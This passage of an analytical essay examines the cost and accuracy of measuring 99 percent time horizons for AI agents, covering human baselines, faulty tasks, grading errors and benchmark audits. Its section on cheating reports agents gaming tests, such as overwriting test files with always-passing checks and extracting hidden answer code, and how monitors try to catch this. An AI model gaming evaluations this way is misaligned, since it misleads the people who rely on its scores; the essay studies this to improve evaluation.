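Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel out, so adding tasks timed on the same sort of people would not reduce them. Reich found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon between about 4 and 23 hours.

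There are good reasons to suspect errors in METR's task lengths, in both directions. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results depend on a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. If those people are faster than ordinary professionals, METR's lengths are too short and the horizons are too low. METR thinks its lengths are probably too long for an expert at work, because its contractors lack the background an employee would have for each task.

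Discarding failed attempts makes the estimated task lengths too short. If someone gives up after five hours, the task would have taken them more than five hours, and discarding the attempt loses that information. When Reich took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. How much of that rise to accept depends on why people failed. If someone stopped because the task was broken or because they could no longer earn a bonus, their attempt isn't evidence that the task is long.

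The growth rate estimate is much more reliable than the horizon estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of Reich's analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor also multiplies all horizons by that factor, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

Reich's one exception is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. The recorded times for the long tasks would then be shorter than the people who did the short tasks would need. Suppose the recorded times for short tasks are right, but typical contractors would need twice the recorded time for long ones. A model with a measured horizon of four hours would then have a true horizon of eight hours, while an old model measured at four minutes would stay at four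 minutes. The true horizon would have grown 120-fold between the two models, compared with a measured 60-fold, so the true doubling time would be about 14 percent shorter than the measured one. Reich has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

The doubling time is of little use to a buyer who wants to know whether an agent can do a four-hour job. The buyer needs the horizon itself, and for that estimate the uncertainty about how long people take is at least as large as the uncertainty about the agent's performance.

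### A budget for one length band

Our rough budget shows how quickly the cost of timing people grows. We assume 300 tasks, about the minimum for a claim of 99 percent reliability in one length band, with three successful baselines for each. We also assume that half of all attempts succeed, as in METR's longer tasks, and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. That makes 1,800 attempts, paid at $100 an hour.

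| Length of each task | Hours of paid work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,800 | $180,000 |
| 8 hours | 14,400 | $1.44 million |
| 1 week (40 hours) | 72,000 | $7.2 million |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 300,600 | about $30 million |

The one-hour band needs fewer hours of work than Kwa and colleagues had collected by March 2025. The month-long band needs about 119 times as many hours as they had collected, or 150 years of one person's work at 2,000 working hours a year.

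Some of these assumptions are probably too optimistic. People have more chances to go wrong on longer tasks, and if only a quarter of month-long attempts succeeded, the cost would double to $60 million. People able to run a month-long project alone may also charge more than $100 an hour. Lee puts the cost of one attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000, using METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. He doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

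The easiest saving is to collect one successful time for each task instead of three, which cuts every figure in the table by two thirds. This loses little accuracy in measuring task length. If people typically differ by a factor of 2.3, a single time is off by about that factor and the mean of three by a factor of 1.6, but most of this error averages out over a set of 300 tasks. So an evaluator who can afford 900 successful baselines learns more from timing 900 tasks once each than from timing 300 tasks three times each, if writing the extra tasks is cheap enough.

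But a baseline also shows that a task can be done, and one success is enough to show this. When nobody succeeds, the evaluator can't tell a hard task from an impossible one. In a test that allows an agent one failure in a hundred, a few impossible tasks are enough to spoil the result. An evaluator who replaces timed people with estimates also loses this check.

Measuring a 50 percent horizon of a month costs far less than measuring a 99 percent one, because it needs fewer tasks. Under the same assumptions, getting one success on each of 30 tasks would take 60 attempts and cost about $1 million. The interval would be wide, but a company or government that cared about the answer could afford the measurement.

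The evaluator also has to pay to run the agents, and to do so again for each new model. Six runs on each of 300 tasks make 1,800 runs. At $10 each, they add $18,000, which hardly matters. But some long tasks need expensive computing of their own. When METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, it allowed each run up to $10,000 for computing and the agent's operation, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026). At that limit, 1,800 runs would cost $18 million per model.

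METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but in practice an evaluation has taken at least one to two weeks. The delays happen because the computing system breaks down, tasks turn out to need repairs, and several people have to review any run that looks like cheating.

Human baselines take far longer. A hundred people working full time would need 18 months for the 1,800 month-long attempts. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, as in METR's figures since 2023, they would grow about 18-fold in that time. Tasks just beyond the reach of current models at the start would probably be easy for new models by the end. Such a project therefore has to start long before anyone needs the result, with tasks that no existing model can do.

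### Very short tasks

For a 99 percent horizon measured in minutes, paying people is the smallest difficulty. On the same assumptions, timing people on 300 five-minute tasks would take 150 hours of work and cost $15,000. Writing 300 varied tasks and checking them for faults would cost much more.

The recorded time for a short task is hard to interpret because people spend much of it reading the instructions and finding out where to enter the answer. In an eight-hour task, these few minutes are less than 1 percent of the total.

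For many short jobs, understanding the request is most of the work, so an evaluator who starts the clock only after the person has read the instructions may miss much of it. A newcomer may spend ten minutes finding a setting that takes 30 seconds to change. On a long task, a newcomer at least has time to catch up.

Human time may also be a poor guide to how difficult short tasks are for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks to see how difficulty for AI systems rises with the time people need. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for an agent than a three-minute one. If an agent's success rate stays close to 99 percent over that whole range, a tiny error in measuring it could move the 99 percent horizon from three minutes to 20. Paying for more careful timing wouldn't fix this, because even accurate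 times would reveal little about difficulty.

METR's contractors fell just short of 95 percent success even on tasks that take seconds, failing 13 of 249 attempts. They were working quickly and for money, so some of these failures were surely slips. When a person fails a 20-second task, the evaluator has to find out whether the person or the task was at fault.

### Why month-long work resists definition

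Very long tasks would be hard to time even with unlimited money, because it is unclear what each person should be doing. In METR's tasks, the worker gets all the instructions at the start, works alone and hands in something a program can grade, but few people spend a month working that way.

Lee points out that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. The goal may change during the work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. He adds that employers have trouble judging even human workers in these conditions.

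Suppose a programmer spends a month building a booking system for a clinic. In the first week, the programmer shows the receptionists a rough version and learns that half the patients book for somebody else, which changes the rest of the month's work. To turn the project into a test, the evaluator could write this discovery into the instructions, but that would remove one of the hardest parts of the job. The evaluator could instead hire people to play the receptionists, but each worker would ask different questions and get different answers, so the three baselines for the task would be times for three somewhat different projects.

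Background knowledge also makes long tasks hard to time. METR's task lengths are meant to reflect how long the work takes a newcomer, but three weeks into a month-long task, the contractor is no longer new to it. The contractor spends part of the month learning things an employee would already know, and nobody can tell afterwards how large that part was. The same task might take a month or a week, depending on who does it.

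Several people could also share most month-long projects. METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other, so an evaluator would have to find projects that take one person a month and that a team of four couldn't finish in about a week. Such projects exist, particularly in research and in tracking down obscure faults, but they are not typical of what people do in a month.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged several such gaps between their tasks and real work, and Witkin quotes their list to criticise their work. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require economising on a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. These omissions are tolerable in a one-hour test, but over a month, dealing with other people and recovering from earlier mistakes may be most of what makes the work difficult, so a test without them would probably overstate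 what an agent can do.

Human baselines are also becoming harder to collect because they are supposed to measure people working without AI, and fewer programmers now work that way. METR observed in its *February 2026 progress report* that many developers use AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any study that measures how long a task takes. METR was discussing its research on developer productivity, but the same habit would affect baselines. A contractor might accept a two-hour ban on AI tools, but a month-long ban is harder to enforce and would deter the up-to-date professionals whom evaluators want.

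### Replacing the stopwatch

Because timing people is so expensive, evaluators have tried other ways to get task lengths. The oldest is to ask an expert, who can estimate the length of a month-long project in an afternoon. METR already depends on such estimates for most of its long tasks, but hardly anyone has checked them at the lengths where they matter. In January 2026, METR had five timed tasks of eight hours or more to compare them with. If experts routinely guess half the true time for long work, the reported horizons of the best models are about half what they should be, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this error.

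Language models can produce the estimates even more cheaply. The researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle made WeirdML, a collection of machine-learning problems with unusual data. He had no timed baselines, so he asked language models to predict how long each problem would take a human researcher and calculated horizons from their answers. This method lets one person add time horizons to an existing test for almost nothing, but it makes one model's horizon depend on another model's estimates of how long people take.

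An experiment by METR offers a small check on such opinions. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers have made 82 successive improvements that cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. To find out how much human work each improvement had taken, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort. The Decoder reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed.

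The agreement is encouraging, but nobody timed the work in either case. The contributors were recalling work they had done over many months, and METR calls the figure very uncertain. In the interviews, they also said that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work. A person or language model estimating a task's length from the finished solution sees none of those failed ideas, which may be most of the work in open-ended research.

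A third substitute dispenses with opinions and works backwards from the results of AI systems. The paper *BRIDGE* (2026) starts with a table of which models succeeded on which tasks, across several tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. In the version that *BRIDGE* uses, the chance that model j succeeds on task i is

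1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply success on that task depends on ability. The next step is to take tasks with known human times and plot difficulty against the logarithm of the time. *BRIDGE* finds roughly a straight line. For a task that nobody has timed, the method then estimates the difficulty from the models' results and reads the human time off the line.

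Used this way, *BRIDGE* reproduced METR's exponential trend, with 50 percent horizons doubling about every six months. This is good evidence that the method works on average for task lengths where models succeed at some tasks and fail at others. The method is much less suited to lengths where models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, which are the hardest to measure.

If every model passes a task, the results set only an upper limit on its difficulty, as would happen with many of the very short tasks needed for a 99 percent horizon. If every model fails, the results set only a lower limit, as with month-long tasks that no current model can do. Difficulty also can't reveal a task's length between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of very different lengths have nearly the same difficulty.

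The method also assumes that problems that are easy for models take people little time, which is part of what evaluators use horizons to investigate. Suppose AI companies train their models heavily on one kind of programming problem, and the models become very good at it. *BRIDGE* would give those problems a low difficulty and hence a short human time, even though people still take as long to solve them as before. An evaluator who had timed people would notice that agents had pulled ahead of them on this kind of work, but one who relied on inferred times would miss it because the tasks would be recorded as shorter.

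All three substitutes become more useful if the evaluator also times people on a random sample of the tasks and compares those times with the estimates. For the 300 month-long tasks in the budget, timing 30 with one success each would cost about $1 million instead of $30 million. Suppose estimated and measured times typically differ by a factor of three on a single task. We calculate that 30 comparisons would then show the estimates' average bias to within a factor of about 1.5, and the evaluator could correct the other 270 lengths accordingly. The sample has to be random because the correction will be too small for the hardest work if the evaluator times only the tasks that contractors are willing to take on, or drops the ones that nobody finishes.

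## Keeping faulty tasks and wrong grades below one percent

Having enough accurately timed tasks won't help much if some of the recorded results are wrong. If an agent truly succeeds on 99 percent of tasks, one false failure per hundred tasks doubles its apparent failure rate. Auditors of well-known agent tests have found faults in a sixth to a third of the tasks, even in tests that experts had already checked.

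### How the two errors combine

False failures lower the recorded success rate and false passes raise it. Let p be the success rate an agent would have if every task were sound and every grade correct. Let a be the share of correct work that the evaluator records as a failure, counting attempts at broken tasks that the agent would have completed if they had been sound. Let b be the share of faulty work that the evaluator records as a success. The recorded success rate is then

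p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 99 percent of attempts, and the evaluator wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct attempts and wrongly accepts 5 percent of faulty ones. In 10,000 attempts, the agent gets 9,900 right, and the evaluator rejects 198 of those. It also accepts five of the 100 faulty attempts. That gives 9,707 recorded successes, or 97.1 percent. Only 95 of the 293 recorded failures are real, about a third, so a developer who studied them would spend most of their time on the evaluator's mistakes.

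The two errors can't cancel out near 99 percent, because there is so little faulty work to accept. Even if the evaluator accepted all 100 faulty attempts, that wouldn't offset the 198 correct ones it rejected.

False passes hide real failures. If there are no false failures, the recorded failure rate is (1 − p)(1 − b), where p is the agent's true success rate and b is the share of faulty work the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts half of all faulty work, an agent that fails 2 percent of the time appears to fail 1 percent of the time. A perfect score on 299 tasks then shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the agent succeeds at least about 98 percent of the time.

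False failures can make a test that requires a perfect score on 299 tasks very hard to pass. If 1 percent of correct results are wrongly marked as failures, even a flawless agent has only a 5 percent chance of passing. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent.

### Correcting the recorded rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards from the recorded success rate s:

p = (s − b) / (1 − a − b).

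In the example, (0.9707 − 0.05) / 0.93 gives back 99 percent. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 and widely used in medicine. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to evaluations graded by a language model. The evaluator estimates a and b from a calibration set, a sample of work for which people have established the right grades.

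The correction works well for an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time. Near 99 percent, it needs a far more precise value of a than anyone is likely to have. Suppose the evaluator in the example knows only that a is between 1 and 3 percent. At 1 percent, the corrected success rate is 97.9 percent, and at 3 percent it is an impossible 100.1 percent. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether the agent fails one task in 50 or none.

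Narrowing that range takes a lot of checking. We calculate that estimating an a of 2 percent to within one percentage point requires regrading about 750 independent pieces of correct work by hand. Estimating it to within a quarter of a point requires about 12,000. For a set of 300 tasks, checking every task and repairing the faulty ones would be less work.

Researchers have already run into this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to measure how often language models recommend products or films that aren't in the catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the two error rates was estimated from only three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, the automatic grader found no defects in one batch of conversations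 where human reviewers confirmed 23, so no formula could have recovered those failures from the grader's results.

Confidence intervals for the corrected rate have problems too. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common methods treat the error rates as exactly known. Rogan and Gladen's own method allows for uncertainty in them, but it relies on the normal approximation and performs poorly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when the grader is weak, meaning that 1 − a − b is small. The grader in our example is strong, with a value of 0.93, but the correction still fails because an error of one percentage point in a is as large as the failure rate the evaluator is trying to measure.

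### Why every 99 percent horizon could be zero

METR points out that if 2 percent of the tasks in a set are broken, it would estimate every model's 99 percent horizon to be zero. Even a flawless agent would score only 98 percent on such a set, so recorded success would never reach 99 percent, however short the tasks. A model that is perfect on ten-minute tasks would get the same horizon as one that often fails them. METR concludes that label noise has to be far below 1 percent.

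(METR's usual two-parameter curve would still produce a number above zero, because its shape forces it to approach 100 percent on very short tasks. That number would come from the shape of the curve, with no data to support it.)

The same errors hardly affect a 50 percent horizon. The table shows our calculation for a = 2 percent and b = 5 percent. We used a success curve on which the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, as is typical of METR's models. The middle column gives the agent's true success rate at the task length where the recorded rate equals the target.

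| Target success rate | True success rate at that length | Error in the measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.4% | 8% too long |
| 80% | 80.6% | 5% too short |
| 95% | 96.8% | 41% too short |
| 99% | no such length | horizon of zero |

An 8 percent error is negligible compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of four or more, so METR could build a useful 50 percent measure from tasks with some faults. A 95 percent horizon can still be measured with this much noise, but the measured value is little more than half the true one.

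### What auditors have found

Test developers have had little reason to get faulty tasks and wrong grades below 1 percent. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers create a test that models mostly fail, watch scores climb to 90 or 95 percent, attribute the remaining errors to label noise and move on to a harder test. Nobody finds out whether those errors were the models' or the test's.

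Researchers built the "platinum" benchmarks from questions in 15 older tests of skills such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key where it was mistaken and dropped questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as a mathematics problem that started with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

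Dropping 27 questions and correcting three answers in SVAMP, a set of 300 word problems, cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. About three quarters of the apparent failures had therefore come from flaws in the test. On most of the sets, such flaws accounted for more than half of the apparent failures.

But some of the failures were real, and noise had been hiding a pattern in them. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems with prime numbers as answers, it made this mistake 20 percent of the time. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, and their successors may well avoid the mistake. The pattern still shows why evaluators can't assume that the last few failures are noise.

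Agent tasks have more ways to go wrong than word problems, because each one needs instructions, working software and a program to grade the result. Three experts reviewed each candidate task to keep faulty ones out of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks.

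Most of the flaws could cause correct solutions to fail. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the instructions. One task called for a program to read Python type hints, but its tests also required a function with a particular name, so an agent that solved the problem using any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

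OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent is not the noise rate of the whole test. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the 500, and did not audit 362 of the tasks. If those 82 are all impossible to pass honestly and the rest are sound, a flawless agent would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4 percent of the test), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). These two careful reviews of the same tasks differ by almost seven percentage points, so an evaluator who needs to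 know *a* to a fraction of a point can't rely on one round of expert review.

Models must have passed some of those broken tasks, because they had reached 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27 percent of the tasks had been impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been 73 percent. Some tests were loose enough to accept incomplete fixes, and models may have guessed or remembered what other tests required.

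The company Datacurve measured both errors in SWE-Bench Pro and in its own rival test, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each test, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. VentureBeat reports that the SWE-Bench Pro graders rejected 24 percent of correct solutions and accepted 8.5 percent of wrong ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1 and 0.3 percent. Thirty tasks and an AI judge can't establish such small rates precisely, and Datacurve had an interest in the result. But even if its figures are right, a flawless agent would score 98.9 percent on DeepSWE, just too low to show a 99 percent success rate.

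False passes can be much more common in other tests. For *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for agent tests, applied it to ten popular ones and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven tests had faulty tasks or setups, and seven had unreliable grading. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, 38 percent of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks, and its score of 38 percent was higher than that of an agent based on GPT-4o.

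They also found the opposite error, a score that was too low. OSWorld tests agents on using a computer, and 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks had broken because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

A test can develop faults after its release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line, in *Benchmarks as Software*. Before release, people and language models had reviewed the tasks and tried to cheat on them. Within months, users had more than 50 open reports of defects, and the audit led to repairs in 28 tasks, nearly a third. About 12 of the 28 needed repairs because an outside software package, service or website had changed.

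In about eight of the tasks, the computing limits were too tight, sometimes even for the reference solution, the known correct answer that comes with each task. Time limits can cause a similar problem. More than half of all failed runs on the repaired test ran out of time, and a customer willing to wait another hour would consider some of those false failures. A claim of 99 percent success therefore has to include the time limit.

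Long and difficult tasks seem even harder to write without errors. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, announced a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after what Tech Jack Solutions describes as an AI-assisted review. Models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar, and Digital Applied (2026) infers from this that the old version had been marking correct answers wrong.

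In its January 2026 revision, METR similarly removed or redefined about a third of its original tasks, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had mistakes or the tasks were too easy to cheat on. Some of those tasks may have given correct results, but a set with that many flawed tasks could not have supported a 99 percent horizon.

Auditors often report the share of recorded failures that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with a, the share of successes recorded as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3 percent of the failures it checked on five tests were wrong, with a confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.0 percent. About two thirds of these were grading errors and the rest were broken tasks. The share of recorded failures that are wrong rises with the agent's success rate. If a is 2 percent and b, the share of failures recorded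 as successes, is 5 percent, then about 2 percent of recorded failures are wrong for an agent that succeeds half the time, compared with 68 percent for one that succeeds 99 percent of the time. Finding few wrong failures for today's agents therefore doesn't show that a test is accurate enough for much better ones.

### Cheating as a source of false passes

An agent can also produce false passes by exploiting the test. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, another programming test, without solving any tasks, by overwriting the test files with a check that always passes.

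Some agents cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates from 25 test scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

These rates are not values of b, the share of faulty work that gets through, because an evaluator may catch the cheating and record a failure, and an agent may cheat more or less often on other tasks. But they are large enough to matter if the cheating goes undetected. If an agent can honestly do 95 percent of the tasks and cheats without getting caught on four fifths of the rest, its recorded success rate is 99 percent. Even at 0.8 percent, the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list, undetected cheating would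 mean that an agent with a recorded failure rate of 1 percent really fails 1.8 percent of the time.

Cheating can also distort a 50 percent horizon when it is common on the longest tasks. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

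Cheating is difficult to find. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR read the runs with suspiciously high scores on tasks with an open-ended scale. Many of its other tasks are pass/fail, so cheating on them doesn't produce an unusual score. For those, METR had a second model read the first model's output and report anything suspicious. Both methods raised a great many false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute also used a model to monitor runs for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but the monitor may still miss some cheating, so the institute treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

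If an evaluator records every flagged run as a failure, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest successes lowers a flawless agent's score to 99 percent. So people have to read the flagged runs before changing any grades. Keeping the tests and answers where the agent can't reach them, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, is better still.

### Cleaning a set of tasks

Evaluators would have found most of the faults above if enough people and programs had tried the tasks before anyone relied on the results. They usually start by running an expert solution to each task through the grader. If the solution passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. Buchanan and colleagues found that rerunning these solutions detected changes in outside software better than asking AI auditors to look for them, so it makes sense to repeat this step before each new evaluation.

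An expert solution won't reveal a grader that is too strict, though. Every task in SWE-bench Verified came with a solution that passed its tests, including the task with the unmentioned function name. The original programmer had chosen that name, so the tests accepted it.

The evaluator needs a second person to solve the task carefully and independently, using only the instructions the agent gets. If that person's solution fails, somebody compares it with the instructions and decides whether the solver or the grader is wrong. One solver may not be enough. If a grader rejects a quarter of valid solutions, one solver has a 25 percent chance of running into the problem. With three solvers, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent.

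The contractors who provide human baselines can also serve as these solvers. The failed attempts that METR leaves out when it calculates task lengths are some of its most useful data for finding faults. Hiring one extra solver per task at $100 an hour would cost $30,000 for 300 one-hour tasks but about $5 million for 300 month-long ones.

A few attempts that should fail are also worth running. An agent that does nothing is almost free to run, and it would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately.

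Next, the evaluator runs several strong models and has people inspect every task that all the models fail. Some of these tasks will just be hard, but if the models easily solve others of the same length, the task may well be broken. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking at odd successes, such as when an agent passes only the difficult tasks, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

AI systems can do some of this inspection, but they can't yet do it alone. Buchanan and colleagues compared their AI auditors' reports with the repairs that went into the final version of Terminal-Bench. The auditors flagged 71 percent of the tasks that needed repair, and 57 percent of their flags were right. This comparison probably overstates their accuracy, since their reports helped decide what to repair. Catching 71 percent of faults would reduce a noise rate of 30 percent to about 9 percent, a big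 improvement but still far above one percent.

### Can careful people reach 99 percent?

The last check is whether skilled people can exceed the target success rate. If careful experts succeed on only 96 percent of the tasks, the evaluator has to find out why they failed the other 4 percent before blaming an agent for similar failures.

Soon after METR published its first time horizons, a member of an online forum used its results for six models to draw trend lines for 80, 95 and 99 percent success, arguing that these were more useful than the 50 percent line. A commenter replied that METR's tasks probably had so much label noise and so many ambiguous instructions that figures of 95 percent or more meant nothing, though 80 percent was probably fine. The commenter proposed timing experts told to keep testing their work until they were very confident in it, and improving the tasks until those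 experts succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Without these changes, a 95 percent line would make AI progress look slower than it was.

The chart's maker thought the method already dealt with most of the noise, because the points came from smoothed curves rather than individual scores, and the gaps between the 50 percent line and the others were averaged over six models. The maker agreed that a human ceiling would be valuable, but cautioned against reading the chart to mean that AI must reach 99 percent to match people, who may well fall short of that themselves.

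The commenter has the stronger argument about noise. Smoothing and averaging reduce errors that differ from one model to the next, but all six models fail a broken task, so averaging their scores leaves that error in place. The commenter's claim about the direction of the error is less certain. Broken tasks do make agents look worse, but undetected cheating, which has become a bigger concern since the exchange, makes them look better.

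METR's existing baselines can't show whether careful people exceed 99 percent, because its contractors were working as fast as they could. People who work carefully should make fewer slips, but if they also take longer, the evaluator has to decide whether the fast time or the careful time counts as the length of the task. Showing that careful people exceed 99 percent takes as many tasks as showing it for an agent. Testing them also helps find faulty tasks, because each failure by a careful expert points either to a human mistake or to a task that needs repair.

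### The bias from checking only failures

Auditing is expensive, so people tend to audit only the tasks that models fail. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, and Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong. This finds false failures efficiently but leaves false passes uncorrected. If the auditors corrected every false failure, a would fall to zero and the recorded success rate would be p + (1 − p)b, which is at least as high as the true rate.

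Suppose an agent correctly completes 294 of 300 tasks, a true success rate of 98 percent. The grader rejects six of the correct solutions and accepts two of the six incorrect ones, so it records ten failures. An auditor inspects those ten and removes the six tasks with wrong grades, which leaves four failures in 294 tasks, or 98.6 percent success. If the auditor also removes one task that the agent really failed, because the task's instructions seem a little unclear, three failures remain in 293 tasks. The measured success rate is now 99.0 percent, although the agent's true rate is still 98 percent.

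Unclear tasks cause a further bias when the auditor looks at only one agent's failures. Suppose 20 tasks have instructions with two reasonable readings, and the grader accepts only one. If the agent happens to choose the accepted reading in ten of them, the auditor sees and removes only the other ten. The first ten stay in the test and count against any other agent that reads them differently.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a test on preparing data for analysis, acknowledges a similar limitation, since its audit covered only the tasks that one agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had failed. Other agents might have failed different tasks and exposed other errors, but each full run took days and cost hundreds of dollars. The paper did try the corrected test on a second agent.

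A model can also pass a faulty task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. An auditor who looked only at GPT-5.2's failures would have missed that task.

Evaluators should choose tasks for audit without regard to the results, or at least audit a random sample of passed runs along with the failures. Reviewers should judge each task before they know how the agents did on it, using removal rules the evaluator set in advance. OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro did something similar. They formed their own view of each task before reading the automatic analysis, although the filter had already chosen which tasks they saw.

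Repairing a faulty task is usually better than removing it. Complicated tasks have more parts that can be wrong, so removing every faulty task tends to make a test simpler. An agent's score is then a worse measure of how well it does complicated work.

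## Grading complex work by hand

Evaluators need people to grade much of the longest work, because a program can check that a list is in order but can't judge whether a report is clear or whether a month of programming work is fit to use. People notice faults that tests miss, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree far more often than one time in a hundred, so their grades need further checks before evaluators can use them to show a 99 percent success rate.

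### Why long tasks outgrow automatic grading

Suppose an agent builds a booking system for a clinic, a job that would take a programmer a month. The evaluator can write a test that two patients can't book the same slot. Writing tests for the whole system is much harder, because there are many good ways to build it. One version might let receptionists drag appointments on a calendar while another uses a form, and the second would fail a test written for the first.

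Other requirements are hard to test, such as whether a worried patient will understand the error messages or whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code. Some faults show up only in use. For example, the system might work correctly until the clinic changes its opening hours, then move every existing appointment by an hour.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by choosing tasks with results that a program can check, as METR did for its time horizons. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring limits the form a solution can take, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgments.

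An agent's score on automatically graded tasks may overstate how useful it is on other work. Companies train their models heavily on problems that a program can check, because each check gives the model immediate feedback. METR therefore expects models to do better on such problems than on work that needs a person's judgment.

### Code that passes its tests

METR has compared the two kinds of grading directly. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent had to write a complete solution to each, which METR ran against tests that the original developers had written and the agent couldn't see.

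The agent passed the tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged that the project couldn't accept any of them without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one didn't correctly do what the task asked.

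METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent's work could therefore still save a developer time, even though it counts as a failure.

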